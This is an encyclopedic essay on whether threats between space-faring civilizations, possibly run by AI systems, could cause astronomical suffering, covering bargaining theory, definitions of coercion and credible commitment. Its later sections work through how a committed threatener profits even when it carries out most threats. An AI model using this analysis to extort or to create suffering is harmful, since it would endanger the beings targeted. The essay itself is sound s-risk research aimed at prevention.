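# Threats and extortion between space-faring civilizations as a source of astronomical suffering

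## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

Space holds far more matter and energy than Earth, and a society with sufficiently advanced technology could use them to support enormous numbers of thinking and feeling minds. If several such societies exist, they will have to settle how to divide these resources. Some researchers worry that one would then try to extort another that cares about suffering, threatening to create suffering on a huge scale unless the other gave up part of its share. If the second society refused and the first carried out its threat, the result might be more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

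A space-faring civilization is one that settles and uses resources beyond its home star, whether its members are biological or AI systems run it. Nobody has observed one, so the worry about threats between them rests on bargaining theory, the record of human conflict and expectations about technology. The literature is small, and much of it comes from people connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that works on preventing very large amounts of future suffering.

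### S-risks

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a similar definition. By 2019 the Center instead required the suffering to be significant relative to all the expected future suffering that people can still influence. The older definition sets a fairly low bar for a civilization that spans galaxies. In a comment on the research preface that the Center posted in December 2019, a reader pointed out that such a civilization would meet it by devoting 0.01% of its resources to programs containing suffering minds, however well the rest of it lived.

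Nothing in the present world qualifies as astronomical suffering under the definition in Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which requires an amount several orders of magnitude above current suffering. By 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, and even this falls short.

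Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk arises when the efficient way for an agent to reach some other goal happens to involve suffering. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, and a future civilization might do something similar by running great numbers of simulated minds for research or entertainment. In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure, repeated across many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, since there is no sign that anything like Earth's wildlife is common in the universe.

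Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls threats an important form of agential s-risk. The fit is a little awkward, because a threatener (the party that makes a threat), unlike a sadist, wants a concession and would rather never have to spend anything on making minds miserable. The 2017 talk avoids this problem by listing conflict as a separate route to s-risks, alongside evil intent and accident, because parties competing for the same resources can end up causing suffering that all of them dislike. The argument from threats doesn't require anyone to be cruel, so it survives a common objection to s-risks, that hardly any agent would have the creation of suffering as its goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself lists this objection among the general reasons to think s-risks very improbable.

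### Suffering-focused views

Many of the people who developed the argument hold a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority, or much extra weight, over creating happiness. On some versions, only a very large amount of happiness can make up for an increase in suffering. Stricter versions, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of happiness justifies a net increase in the most intense suffering. A related position, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, holds that adding a life with more suffering than happiness makes the world worse, while adding a happy life is at best neutral.

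An example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) shows how much these views can differ. In a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings, an s-risk comes true and creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy beings. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would still consider this future very good. Someone who gives intense suffering strict priority might prefer that this future had never existed.

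One can accept the argument about threats without holding a suffering-focused view, since the argument is a prediction about what powerful parties might do. The view affects how much executed threats (those carried out because the target did not comply) should count against everything good in the future. A civilization that held such a view would also be an obvious target, since a threatener would know exactly what that civilization most wanted to prevent.

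### Three notions from bargaining theory

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. For example, two civilizations may be able to share a galaxy or fight over it. Both would prefer many of the possible divisions to a war, but each wants a larger share.

The disagreement outcome is what the parties get if they make no deal. It sets a floor, because no party has reason to accept less than it would get by walking away, and it also influences how far above that floor the deal lands. The best-known rule for picking a deal, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. Suppose two parties divide a total of S, each values its share in proportion to its size, and without a deal they would get a and b. Nash's rule then gives the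 first party (S + a − b)/2. The first party can therefore get more by raising a or, as in extortion, by lowering b. If lowering b also lowers a, but by less, the first party still gains half the difference.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Jesse Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries claim a territory worth d to each of them. The first would win a war with probability p, and each would lose c by fighting. The expected payoff from fighting is pd − c for the first country and (1 − p)d − c for the second. Suppose that both trust a war simulator that gives the first country the same probability p of winning. If they run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner, their expected payoffs become pd and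 (1 − p)d, so each country is better off by c.

This works only if the country that loses the draw actually hands over the territory. Both countries therefore need to make what theorists call a credible commitment, which binds their future conduct in a way the other side has good reason to believe. Clifton sees the same kind of waste in executed threats as in war. The threatener uses resources to cause harm, the target suffers it, and there is usually some deal that both would have preferred.

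### The five premises

Researchers have stated the argument in various ways, but seldom in full. The version below, reconstructed from their writings, has five premises, each followed by what would defeat it.

1. **Several powerful parties with different values will bargain over cosmic resources.** This would be false if a single party took control of everything within reach before it met any rival.
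2. **Some of these parties can bind themselves credibly to future conduct.** If even very advanced agents cannot show one another what they are going to do, a target has little reason to take a costly threat seriously.
3. **Creating suffering gives leverage over parties that care about it.** The leverage vanishes if those parties reliably refuse to pay and would-be threateners know it.
4. **Threateners will carry out some of their threats.** Were every threat to end in payment, or in some harmless settlement, targets would lose resources but the threats would add no suffering.
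5. **The resources involved make the resulting suffering vast.** That would not follow if artificial minds cannot suffer and biological ones are too expensive to create in astronomical numbers.

The argument concludes that threats between space-faring civilizations are an s-risk. This conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubt about each adds up to considerable doubt about the whole. However, none of the premises has to hold everywhere, because with enough parties and time, a small share of threats going wrong might be sufficient.

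Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. Targets would always give in if the threat of suffering gave perfect leverage, so threateners would never have to carry it out, and nobody would bother to make threats that gave no leverage. Threats are carried out only between these extremes, where threateners expect to succeed often enough to try but are sometimes mistaken. Any defence of the argument has to explain why very intelligent agents would end up in this situation when both sides can see that an executed threat is a loss for both.

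The ability to make binding commitments, the subject of premise 2, can also do both harm and good. It supports extortion, but treaties and trade depend on it too, and Clifton notes that improvements in it seem to have brought human societies large gains. Peaceful bargaining between civilizations would probably depend on the same technology that would make threats credible.

### Where the argument came from

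The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, as the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* records. One of its founders, according to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik*, was the writer of that name, who did much to establish the study of wild animal welfare. The institute's 2016 essay credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk in 2013. The same essay contains an early version of the threat argument, in a single sentence: where one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, threatening to bring about bad states of affairs could serve as an extortion tactic. (The institute was still revising the essay in August 2019, so the sentence may be younger than 2016.)

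Baumann developed the idea more fully in writings from 2017 onwards, which treat threats as a subject in their own right. He proposes a remedy called a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless if thwarted and draws threats away from what an agent really cares about. In his typology, he describes all such scenarios as informed guesses for illustration and allows that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

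Clifton's research agenda appeared in January 2020, two months before the institute that published it was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The agenda covers failures of cooperation in general, including war, coercion and arms races that leave everyone worse off, and says little about suffering. In the preface, the Center made the stronger claim that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It cited the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous threats and expected AI to raise the stakes. It gave no estimate of probability or size, so the claim is best read as the judgement of people who had thought about the question for some years.

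A reviewer in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, reached a similar judgement by elimination. The reviewer reasoned that an AI system with no moral concerns would have little reason to want humans to suffer rather than not exist, so conflict and executed threats were the most plausible way for that to happen. The reader with the 0.01% example disagreed, because ordinary by-product suffering in a large enough civilization would pass the threshold without any conflict. The reviewer then narrowed the claim to s-risks in which agents deliberately optimize for suffering. People who work on the subject have not settled the ranking. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of questions on a website devoted to s-risks, includes the question of whether threats are the most likely mechanism for very bad futures or are too improbable to rank first.

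In August 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-run future could go as well as possible, took up the worry in *Convergence and Compromise*. Forethought does not take a suffering-focused view, and the paper says that people should be highly uncertain about which theory of value is correct. It asks whether groups with different values could trade their way to an excellent future, and finds that threats that are carried out could spoil the result even for many people who care about good things as much as bad ones. It also notes how little has been published on threats, and suggests that researchers hesitate to spread their work because merely learning about threats can make them more likely. Outsiders can therefore see only part of the debate.

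### Who would be bargaining

The argument applies to alien civilizations. If two societies that evolved around different stars expand until they meet, they have a bargaining problem, and they may have no other common ground. But there is no evidence that aliens exist. Forethought's researchers think that even a very advanced society might be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

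The other candidates are separate descendants of Earth, and most of the literature has conflicts of earthly origin in mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that if people or their machines begin to settle space before humanity has thought through its moral disagreements, the distances between the resulting societies could make it very hard for them to coordinate later. They would take their disagreements with them, and perhaps develop new ones. The center's *Risk factors for s-risks* lists strongly divergent values as a factor that raises the risk of worst-case outcomes from escalating conflict. Rival groups might also divide up space while still living on one planet, in which case the threats would begin before there were separate civilizations. Clifton and Forethought mostly write about this earlier stage, so applying their work to societies light-years apart takes an extra step.

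Researchers expect AI systems to do much of the bargaining, whoever the parties are. Software is easy to copy and may surpass human problem-solving. An AI system with fixed goals also has an incentive to ensure that its successors keep them, so a disagreement between two such systems could last a very long time. Clifton adds reasons specific to bargaining. AI systems may be able to make commitments that humans cannot, modify themselves or build successors, and model other agents far more closely, for example by reading their source code. Forethought's researchers imagine great numbers of superintelligent delegates that seek deals for the people they represent and seal them with unbreakable contracts.

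The bargainers may not be the rational agents of game theory. Clifton points out that humans may keep control of some systems, and that others may learn human-like habits from their training, such as punishing unfair offers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Many experiments have found this behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People commonly reject low offers, even though accepting would get them more money. A bargainer with the same disposition might carry out a threat after it had stopped being useful.

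## What counts as a threat, and why suffering could be used as one

A threat, as the term is used here, is a commitment to harm the target unless it complies. The harm must leave the target worse off than if the threatener had made no proposal, and inflicting it must not otherwise be worthwhile for the threatener. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or concessions. Most unwelcome proposals in bargaining are not threats in this sense.

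### An example with numbers

Suppose two space-faring civilizations, A and B, each hold a large number of galaxies. A cares about suffering wherever it occurs, and B does not. B demands 10 galaxies from A and commits to using 1 of its own, if A refuses, to create suffering that A would mind as much as losing 20 galaxies.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A complies | −10 | +10 |
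| A refuses and B carries out the threat | −20 | −1 |
| A refuses and B backs down | 0 | 0 |

If A believes the threat, it expects to lose 10 by complying and 20 by refusing. Once A has refused, B would do better to back down, because carrying out the threat loses it a galaxy and gains it nothing, as the last two rows show. (The zeros in the last row ignore any damage to B's reputation.) Compliance only moves galaxies from one party to the other, whereas carrying out the threat creates a combined loss of 21 and benefits nobody.

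Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, analysed a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. He observed that threats tend to be implausible, because carrying one out would hurt the threatener or even be irrational. To overcome this, a threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear to be irrational.

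The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), explained why freedom of choice is a weakness for a threatener. Once the target has defied the threat, both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment. A target that can see a loophole will expect the threatener to use it, so the threatener should leave itself as little discretion as it can. In a passage that The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes, Schelling says the threatener must arrange its own incentives so that it would actually want to follow through. The threatened act can still be "not otherwise worth doing", because that phrase excludes any incentives the threatener has arranged for the sake of the threat. Suppose B hands 5 galaxies to a third party that will keep them unless B follows through, so that B would lose more by backing down than by following through.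 This is still a threat, since B would never have created the suffering if it had not made the threat.

B must also commit to not creating the suffering if A complies. A would gain nothing by complying if it thought B would create the suffering regardless. If the chance of suffering were 90% after a refusal and 40% after compliance, for example, complying would reduce A's expected loss from the suffering by 10. That equals what A would give up by complying, so A would only break even.

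Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a more formal test in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter either lets a default outcome happen or makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. To count as a threat, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and worse for the victim than the default, and carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either the default or backing down. Armstrong's definition is broad enough to include threatening to walk away from a deal. A threat becomes extortion when carrying it out would also leave the victim worse off than the default. B's proposal meets all these conditions. Walking away from a deal leaves the other side no worse off than the default, so it doesn't count as a threat under the narrower definition used here.

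### Offers, warnings, deterrence and war

A threat and an offer can have the same wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life", and the company might be making a life-saving offer. To tell the two apart, philosophers compare the outcome the recipient likes less with what would normally happen. The robber's proposal is a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their valuables. A travel agent makes an offer, since a customer who refuses only goes without a holiday she wouldn't normally have had.

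According to *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, someone whose promise works must then deliver what they promised, while someone whose threat works has to give up nothing further. B would therefore much rather get 10 galaxies by threatening than by buying them.

A threat makes a danger conditional in order to get something from the hearer, while a warning just tells the hearer about a danger. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* classifies a threat as two speech acts in one, a commitment by the speaker and an attempt to get the hearer to do something, and puts warnings in a different category. A country can also threaten without words, by moving troops to a border. The philosopher Henry Ian Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that the purpose of a threat is to change the conditions under which the other party decides, whereas a warning only describes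 those conditions.

The line between a warning and a threat can blur when the speaker is the source of the danger. Schelling remarks in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had rechecked that night whether it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a policy decision, and harder to take for granted. Saying that you will defend your home is close to a warning. B's proposal is at the other extreme, because it commits B to something B would plainly prefer not to do.

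Deterrent threats aim to stop the target from doing something, and compellent threats aim to make it act. *Credible Commitments*, a set of course notes, argues that compellent threats need a deadline because the target can otherwise stall. During the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. The notes call this exceedingly bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the time to finish installing their missiles. B's demand is compellent, so it needs a deadline as well as a penalty.

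In open war, B would seize the galaxies whatever A decided. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* calls this physical coercion. Volitional coercion instead arranges someone's situation so that they have to act in a certain way to avoid harm. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which still shapes the philosophical debate, dealt only with the volitional kind. In simplified form, Nozick held that P coerces Q out of an action if P wants to prevent the action and credibly tells Q that P will make it less attractive, and Q holds back partly for that reason.

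Nozick made success part of coercion, so a robber whose victim refuses has at most attempted it. Most theorists agree, though others, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that may fail. Neither side is wrong, but refused threats matter most for suffering, and a definition limited to successful threats would leave out the cases that might produce an s-risk.

### Which baseline

All of this presupposes a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. People seldom dispute the baseline in everyday life, and when they do, they often disagree about whether it should be what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because the slave can only gain, but it is a threat if the baseline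 is what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat him at all.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide every case, even when the predicted and moral baselines are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility company would be coercing anyone whose supply it cut off for not paying. On Alan Wertheimer's openly moral account, the usual starting point for later work, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, and it coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

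A moral baseline would be awkward to use between civilizations that disagree about morality, and it is a poor tool for predicting suffering. The slave owner's proposal is vile, but a slave who refuses it suffers only the beatings the owner was already going to inflict. B's threat, if A refuses, leads to suffering that would not otherwise have occurred. A predictive baseline captures this difference. It also classifies the owner's proposal as an offer, which seems acceptable as long as nobody takes the word as praise.

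Judging a threat against what was expected to happen also has a problem. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer. The price rise doesn't count as a threat if we also require that the harm not be otherwise worth doing, because the merchant has a good reason to refuse the old price whether or not refusing puts pressure on anyone.

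Armstrong thinks disagreement over the default is a key reason extortion is so hard to identify. In 1962 the Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, whereas the Soviets assumed that countries could place missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to move the default. One may say he wants peace but can't be sure of controlling his army, so that the other side makes concessions to prevent an attack nobody has openly threatened.

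Civilizations that have never met have no past dealings, and perhaps no common norms, to appeal to. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that "do nothing" is the natural reference point in ordinary life, since most people never deal with most others. In space, this would mean that each civilization keeps the galaxies it has settled and runs them as though the other did not exist. B's proposal is clearly a threat on this baseline. But the baseline doesn't settle who should get empty space that both could reach. Each would have taken all of it if the other did not exist, so each can claim the entire region.

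Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes the Cold War superpowers as rivals in a contest that had no clear default and that neither could leave. Elsewhere he distinguishes extortion ("give me something or I'll hurt you") from brinkmanship ("offer me something or I'll wreck our deal"), but he considers them essentially the same for two lone superpowers. He also argues that settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, because parties can adjust once they know it. Two civilizations might therefore benefit from agreeing on a boundary early, even an arbitrary one.

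In the example, the result of Nash's rule depends on the baseline. If the parties treat "no threat" as the disagreement outcome, A gives B nothing. If they treat the executed threat as the disagreement outcome, with B at −1 and A at −20, A gives B 9.5 galaxies, almost exactly what B demanded.

### Hard cases

Suppose that B has long protected A's outposts from some natural hazard and now says it will stop unless A pays. B is asking a price, perhaps a harsh one, rather than making a threat, because it would save resources by stopping. This holds even though A had come to expect the help and would be worse off without it. The proposal would be a threat if B's own outposts depended on the same protection, so that B would lose by ending it.

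The case is more complicated if B is the reason that A needs help. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for very low pay, having prevented anyone from building boats. Zimmerman holds that the job offer is coercive, because the right baseline is how the islander would have fared without the employer's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the coercion, if there is any, lies in stopping the boats. The reply seems the better guide for civilizations, so a search for threats should cover how B made A dependent as well as what B now proposes.

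If civilization B settles a star for its own use, and civilization A wanted that star too, that is ordinary competition. The harm to A is a side effect, and B would have settled the star even if A had never heard of it. If the star is worthless to B and B proposes to occupy it unless A meets its demands, that is a threat. Most real cases would fall between these two. Armstrong describes a photographer who accidentally photographs an adulterous couple and charges them a reasonable fee to suppress the picture, and then a photographer who works in places where such couples meet. In a third case, the photographers have no plan to extort anyone, but only those who work in such places can make a living. Similarly, a civilization could benefit from holding stars that others want without intending extortion.

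Retaliation against an attack meets the definition of a threat if the defender announces it in advance and would gain nothing from carrying it out once attacked. Schelling describes a game in which one player plans a move that would benefit it at the other's expense, and the other prevents this by credibly threatening a response that would hurt them both. Whether the defender has also committed extortion depends on whether giving up a planned attack counts as a concession. It does on a strictly predictive baseline, but most people would want a moral baseline here, on which it does not. The answer has limited importance for s-risks, because if the announced retaliation consists of creating suffering, its victims suffer just as much when the threat was justified.

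The most difficult case is a party that has its own reasons for doing something the target hates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Smith watches television, which Jones strongly disapproves of, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee. Gorr counts this as coercive. On the definition used here it isn't even a threat, since Smith would have watched television anyway. If B ran simulations containing suffering minds because it found the results useful, and A paid it to stop, both would gain and there would be less suffering.

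Once B knows what A will give it to stop, it has a reason to take up more habits of this kind, or to exaggerate how much it values the ones it has. From outside, a simulation that B runs for research might look exactly like one that it runs so that A will offer something to end it. Whether B is making a threat depends, under the definition, on what B would have done if A had not cared, and A may be unable to find that out. Baumann finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides, and suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem in preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

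### Why the threat would be to create suffering

B could threaten to destroy A's property or kill its people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to use. She demands $1,000. Carrying out her threat would do twenty times as much damage as it costs her, the same ratio as B's. But Alice can't threaten to destroy more than Bob owns, and she needs a button that reaches his money. A civilization can defend its galaxies and its population, so an attacker has to get through those defences.

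Suffering that B creates in its own territory avoids both limits. B needs no weapon that can reach A, only the ability to create minds that suffer and some way to convince A that it will. The harm to A also does not depend on what A owns, because it comes from A's concern for strangers. The same threat would not move a civilization that cared only about its own members.

Schelling describes two games that, played separately, give neither player anything to threaten with. In one, the players' interests conflict and the result is fixed. In the other, they want the same thing and would simply do it. Played together, the games allow extortion, because one player can threaten to spoil the second unless the other gives way in the first. This fits A and B well, since they disagree about the 10 galaxies but agree about B's spare galaxy, which A does not want full of suffering and B has better uses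 for. B links the two by threatening to fill the spare galaxy with suffering unless A gives way on the 10.

Threats to kill also differ in that B needs a victim who would otherwise have lived, and A's people are protected by A's defences. B could threaten its own population, but carrying out the threat would destroy whatever it values in them. It can instead create new minds to use as victims, but running them takes resources.

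A threatener can also inflict suffering in any quantity. Schelling argues that a threat is more credible if the threatener can divide it into small steps and carry out the first few as a lesson. He contrasts forcibly evicting a tenant with shutting off the tenant's utilities, which starts mildly and gets worse the longer the tenant holds out. B could similarly use a small part of its galaxy first and more for each year that A refused to comply. Carrying out the threat in steps is also dangerous, because some suffering would occur even if A gave in fairly soon.

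Suffering also has weaknesses as a threat. Schelling holds that a punishment should have a clearly discernible effect, but A may be unable to see what happens inside B's territory. B also has to know what A cares about, since it can only exploit what it believes A values.

Nobody knows how many resources it would take to create suffering. The figure of 20 units of loss for 1 galaxy is an assumption that combines a physical quantity, how much suffering a galaxy's resources can produce, with a moral one, how heavily A counts that suffering. The physical quantity may be small if artificial minds cannot suffer. The threat gives A a reason to give in only if A expects a loss greater than the 10 galaxies that B demands.

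### Would expanding civilizations care?

Threatening to cause suffering gives no leverage if the civilizations that end up controlling galaxies are indifferent to it. Jim Buhler argues in a 2023 series of posts on which values will control the future that selection pushes toward such indifference. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* starts from the premise that some values favour expansion more than others. A group that values expansion for its own sake will probably settle more of space, or settle it more efficiently, than one that hates directly causing something like pollution in space. The groups that expand most end up with most of the resources, so values that favour expansion become more common among the powerful.

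Buhler separates selection within a civilization from selection between civilizations. The economist Robin Hanson described the first in 1998. If nobody has property rights in untouched territory, the colonists at the front of a wave of colonization should come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. Buhler expects this internal selection to be much stronger than selection between civilizations unless a civilization fixes its values early, and thinks advanced AI would speed it up. He suggests the thesis supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilizations "don't care (much) about suffering".

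A process that favours expansion would also favour indifference to suffering only if concern about suffering slowed civilizations down. A commenter on the post suggests that it could, because if reaching the most advanced technology required running programs that suffer, civilizations that refused would fall behind those that didn't. The commenter adds that this depends on how many routes to the technology exist, since a civilization with scruples could take another one.

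*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later review of the same kind of pressure, also considers a series of nearly winner-takes-all races. It concludes that people should expect a narrower range of values among those who shape space-faring civilizations.

Buhler calls the selection effect trivially true but its strength very uncertain. He doubts that it is strong mainly because nearly every goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources first and pursue the goal afterwards. Carl Shulman, whom he cites, argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with happy people would be nearly as eager to expand as agents who want only to spread. Compassionate agents could reason in the same way. Another reader pointed out that with good enough propulsion, even slightly expansionist civilizations would travel at about the speed of light, so there would be little difference in speed for selection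 to act on.

A third critic thought that selection needs many diverse agents competing over a long period, and that the pressure among people now competing to control advanced AI is fairly weak. Buhler answered that the race for space has not begun. He imagined one faction that expands however it can and another that expands only where it is safe. He expected the second to lose the race, or to join the first and be pushed out for slowing it down.

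Centauri Dreams' essay *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) takes the opposing view that ethics and empathy grow as civilizations become more complex. Its evidence is human history, including Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence. But that history covers only one species, and greater restraint among people who depend on one another doesn't show that they will care about minds on the far side of a galaxy. Buhler's argument doesn't rely on history in this way, but it requires a long period of competition in which values can change. It therefore fits old alien civilizations better than rival groups from Earth that divide up space early in its settlement, since those groups would still have roughly the values they set out with, some compassionate and some not.

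If Buhler is right and concern for suffering becomes rarer, there will be fewer targets but more parties willing to make the threat. If a share c of civilizations cares about the suffering of strangers, and they meet at random, the chance that a meeting is between one that cares and one that doesn't is 2c(1 − c). That chance is 9.5% if 95% of civilizations care, 50% if half do, 18% if a tenth do and about 2% if one in a hundred does. Selection would therefore make dangerous meetings about five times as common if it reduced the share from 95% to half, but would make them rare if it continued until only 1% cared.

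In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler makes the related point that if aliens cared more about suffering than the AI systems acting for Earth did, conflict would be relatively unlikely to cause much of it. But a civilization that cares slightly about suffering might still threaten to cause it. If B minded the suffering a tenth as much as A does, it would lose the equivalent of 3 galaxies rather than 1 by carrying out its threat.

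### Does compassion make a party easier to exploit?

Caring about suffering makes A easier to extort in one respect. If A were indifferent to suffering, B could threaten only A's people and property. The more weight A puts on suffering, the more B can demand. A considers the threatened suffering as bad as losing 20 galaxies, so if it looked at this threat in isolation, it would give up as many as 20 to prevent it. If it cared twice as much, it would give up as many as 40.

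But a target can care about a harm and still refuse to give in to prevent it. Kidnappers depend on the love of the victim's relatives, and Schelling once suggested that a law confining the relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make ransom unprofitable, though he admitted this was perhaps impractical. The relatives would still love the victim but would be unable to pay. Armstrong notes that a single target facing many possible extorters has an incentive to resist even when that means heavy losses, since giving in encourages the others. A compassionate target's reason to resist is stronger than a selfish one's, because it also cares about the suffering in every later threat, and because giving in hands 10 galaxies to a civilization that has just shown itself willing to create suffering.

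How a society weighs these considerations may depend on its other values. One reader replied to Armstrong that France pays ransoms for hostages because it gives priority to the individual life, whereas Israel sends commandos. The contrast is crude, but it fits the idea that two societies can both care a great deal about hostages and still disagree about what to do for them.

A target might also hide its compassion. Because a threat depends on what the threatener believes the target values, Baumann mentions misrepresenting one's values as a possible defence, without pursuing it. The defence would be hard to keep up for a civilization with a long public record of helping strangers, or for one whose AI systems others can inspect. It would also prevent some good bargains. If B causes suffering for its own reasons, it can't offer to reduce that suffering in exchange for something from A unless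 it knows that A would value the reduction.

If compassionate civilizations regularly gave in to threats, they would lose galaxies to civilizations that don't care about suffering. Extortion would then select against compassion, as the race to expand does, but unlike that race it would continue after all of space had been settled.

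## Why a threat might be carried out

A and B would both prefer any deal in which A gives up fewer than 20 galaxies to B carrying out its threat, even a deal made after A has refused B's demand. If B does carry out the threat, something must have stopped them from reaching such a deal.

Wars pose the same puzzle, and political scientists have studied it for much longer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players dividing $100, each of whom can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why leaders missed a deal that was better for both sides, not just that a state expected to gain by fighting.

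Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One side may know something the other does not and have a reason to lie about it, or the two may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that some disputes are over things that cannot be divided. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series on conflict between AI systems, adds a possibility that Fearon rules out by assumption. There may be several deals that both sides would honour, and each side may hold out for a different one.

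Executed threats are harder to explain than wars. An army that attacks after talks fail may still win the territory, but a civilization that creates suffering after its target has refused its demands wins nothing from the target. A rational threatener would follow through only if it had bound itself to do so beforehand, or if it gained something from the target's loss or from the reactions of other parties.

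### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose B builds an AI system that will fill a galaxy with suffering minds unless A pays by a deadline, and that B itself cannot switch off. B decides whether to build it before A answers, when the threat might still bring in 10 galaxies. Let p be the chance that A pays. B gains 10 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so the threat is worth making if

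10p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/11.

A loses 10 if it gives in. If it refuses, it loses 20 if B carries out the threat and nothing if B doesn't. A therefore does better to give in if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to carry out the threat.

B gains on average from a threat if the chance that its target gives in is above a threshold of about 9%. If B threatens 100 civilizations like A and just 10 give in, it gains 100 galaxies, uses 90 to carry out the other threats and ends up 10 ahead. Its targets lose the equivalent of 1,900 galaxies. At the threshold, B breaks even while carrying out ten of every eleven threats. A threatener could therefore be rational and right about the odds and still carry out the great majority of its threats. The threshold falls further if suffering takes few resources to produce. If carrying out the threat used a tenth of a galaxy, one target in about a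 hundred giving in would be enough.

This calculation depends above all on B having truly bound itself, with none of the loopholes Schelling warned about. The commitment has to hold even if B or its successors want to abandon it. It also has to hold if A refuses and then offers a galaxy or two in exchange for B dropping the threat, because otherwise every target would refuse first and negotiate afterwards.

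The calculation also assumes that B loses only the 1 galaxy by carrying out the threat. If other civilizations punished B by taking 9 more, the threshold would rise from 9% to 50%. p must also stay above the threshold as news of earlier refusals spreads, which is doubtful if targets learn from one another.

B could instead commit to carrying out the threat only with some probability. If a random process that both sides trusted made the decision, with a 60% chance of creating the suffering, A would expect to lose 12 by refusing and would still do better to give in. Each refusal would then lead to less suffering on average, but B could profit even if only 6% of its targets gave in.

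None of this explains why A would refuse. If A could see that B had bound itself to carry out the threat, and were free to choose, it would give in. A threat is carried out only if the target refuses even though the threatener really has bound itself.

### Not knowing what the other side will bear

One reason is that the threatening civilization, B, may misjudge how much its target, A, cares about the threatened suffering. Suppose A is sure that B will follow through, and that doing so would use up 1 of B's galaxies. B thinks the suffering is equally likely to be as bad for A as losing any amount from 0 to 40 galaxies, and A will pay if that loss exceeds the demand. A demand for 10 galaxies then fails a quarter of the time and earns B 7.25 on average. B does best by demanding 19.5, which earns it 9.5 on average but fails in 49% of cases. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes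 the same choice for states. A state that offers its rival more is less likely to end up at war but keeps less if the rival accepts, and the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

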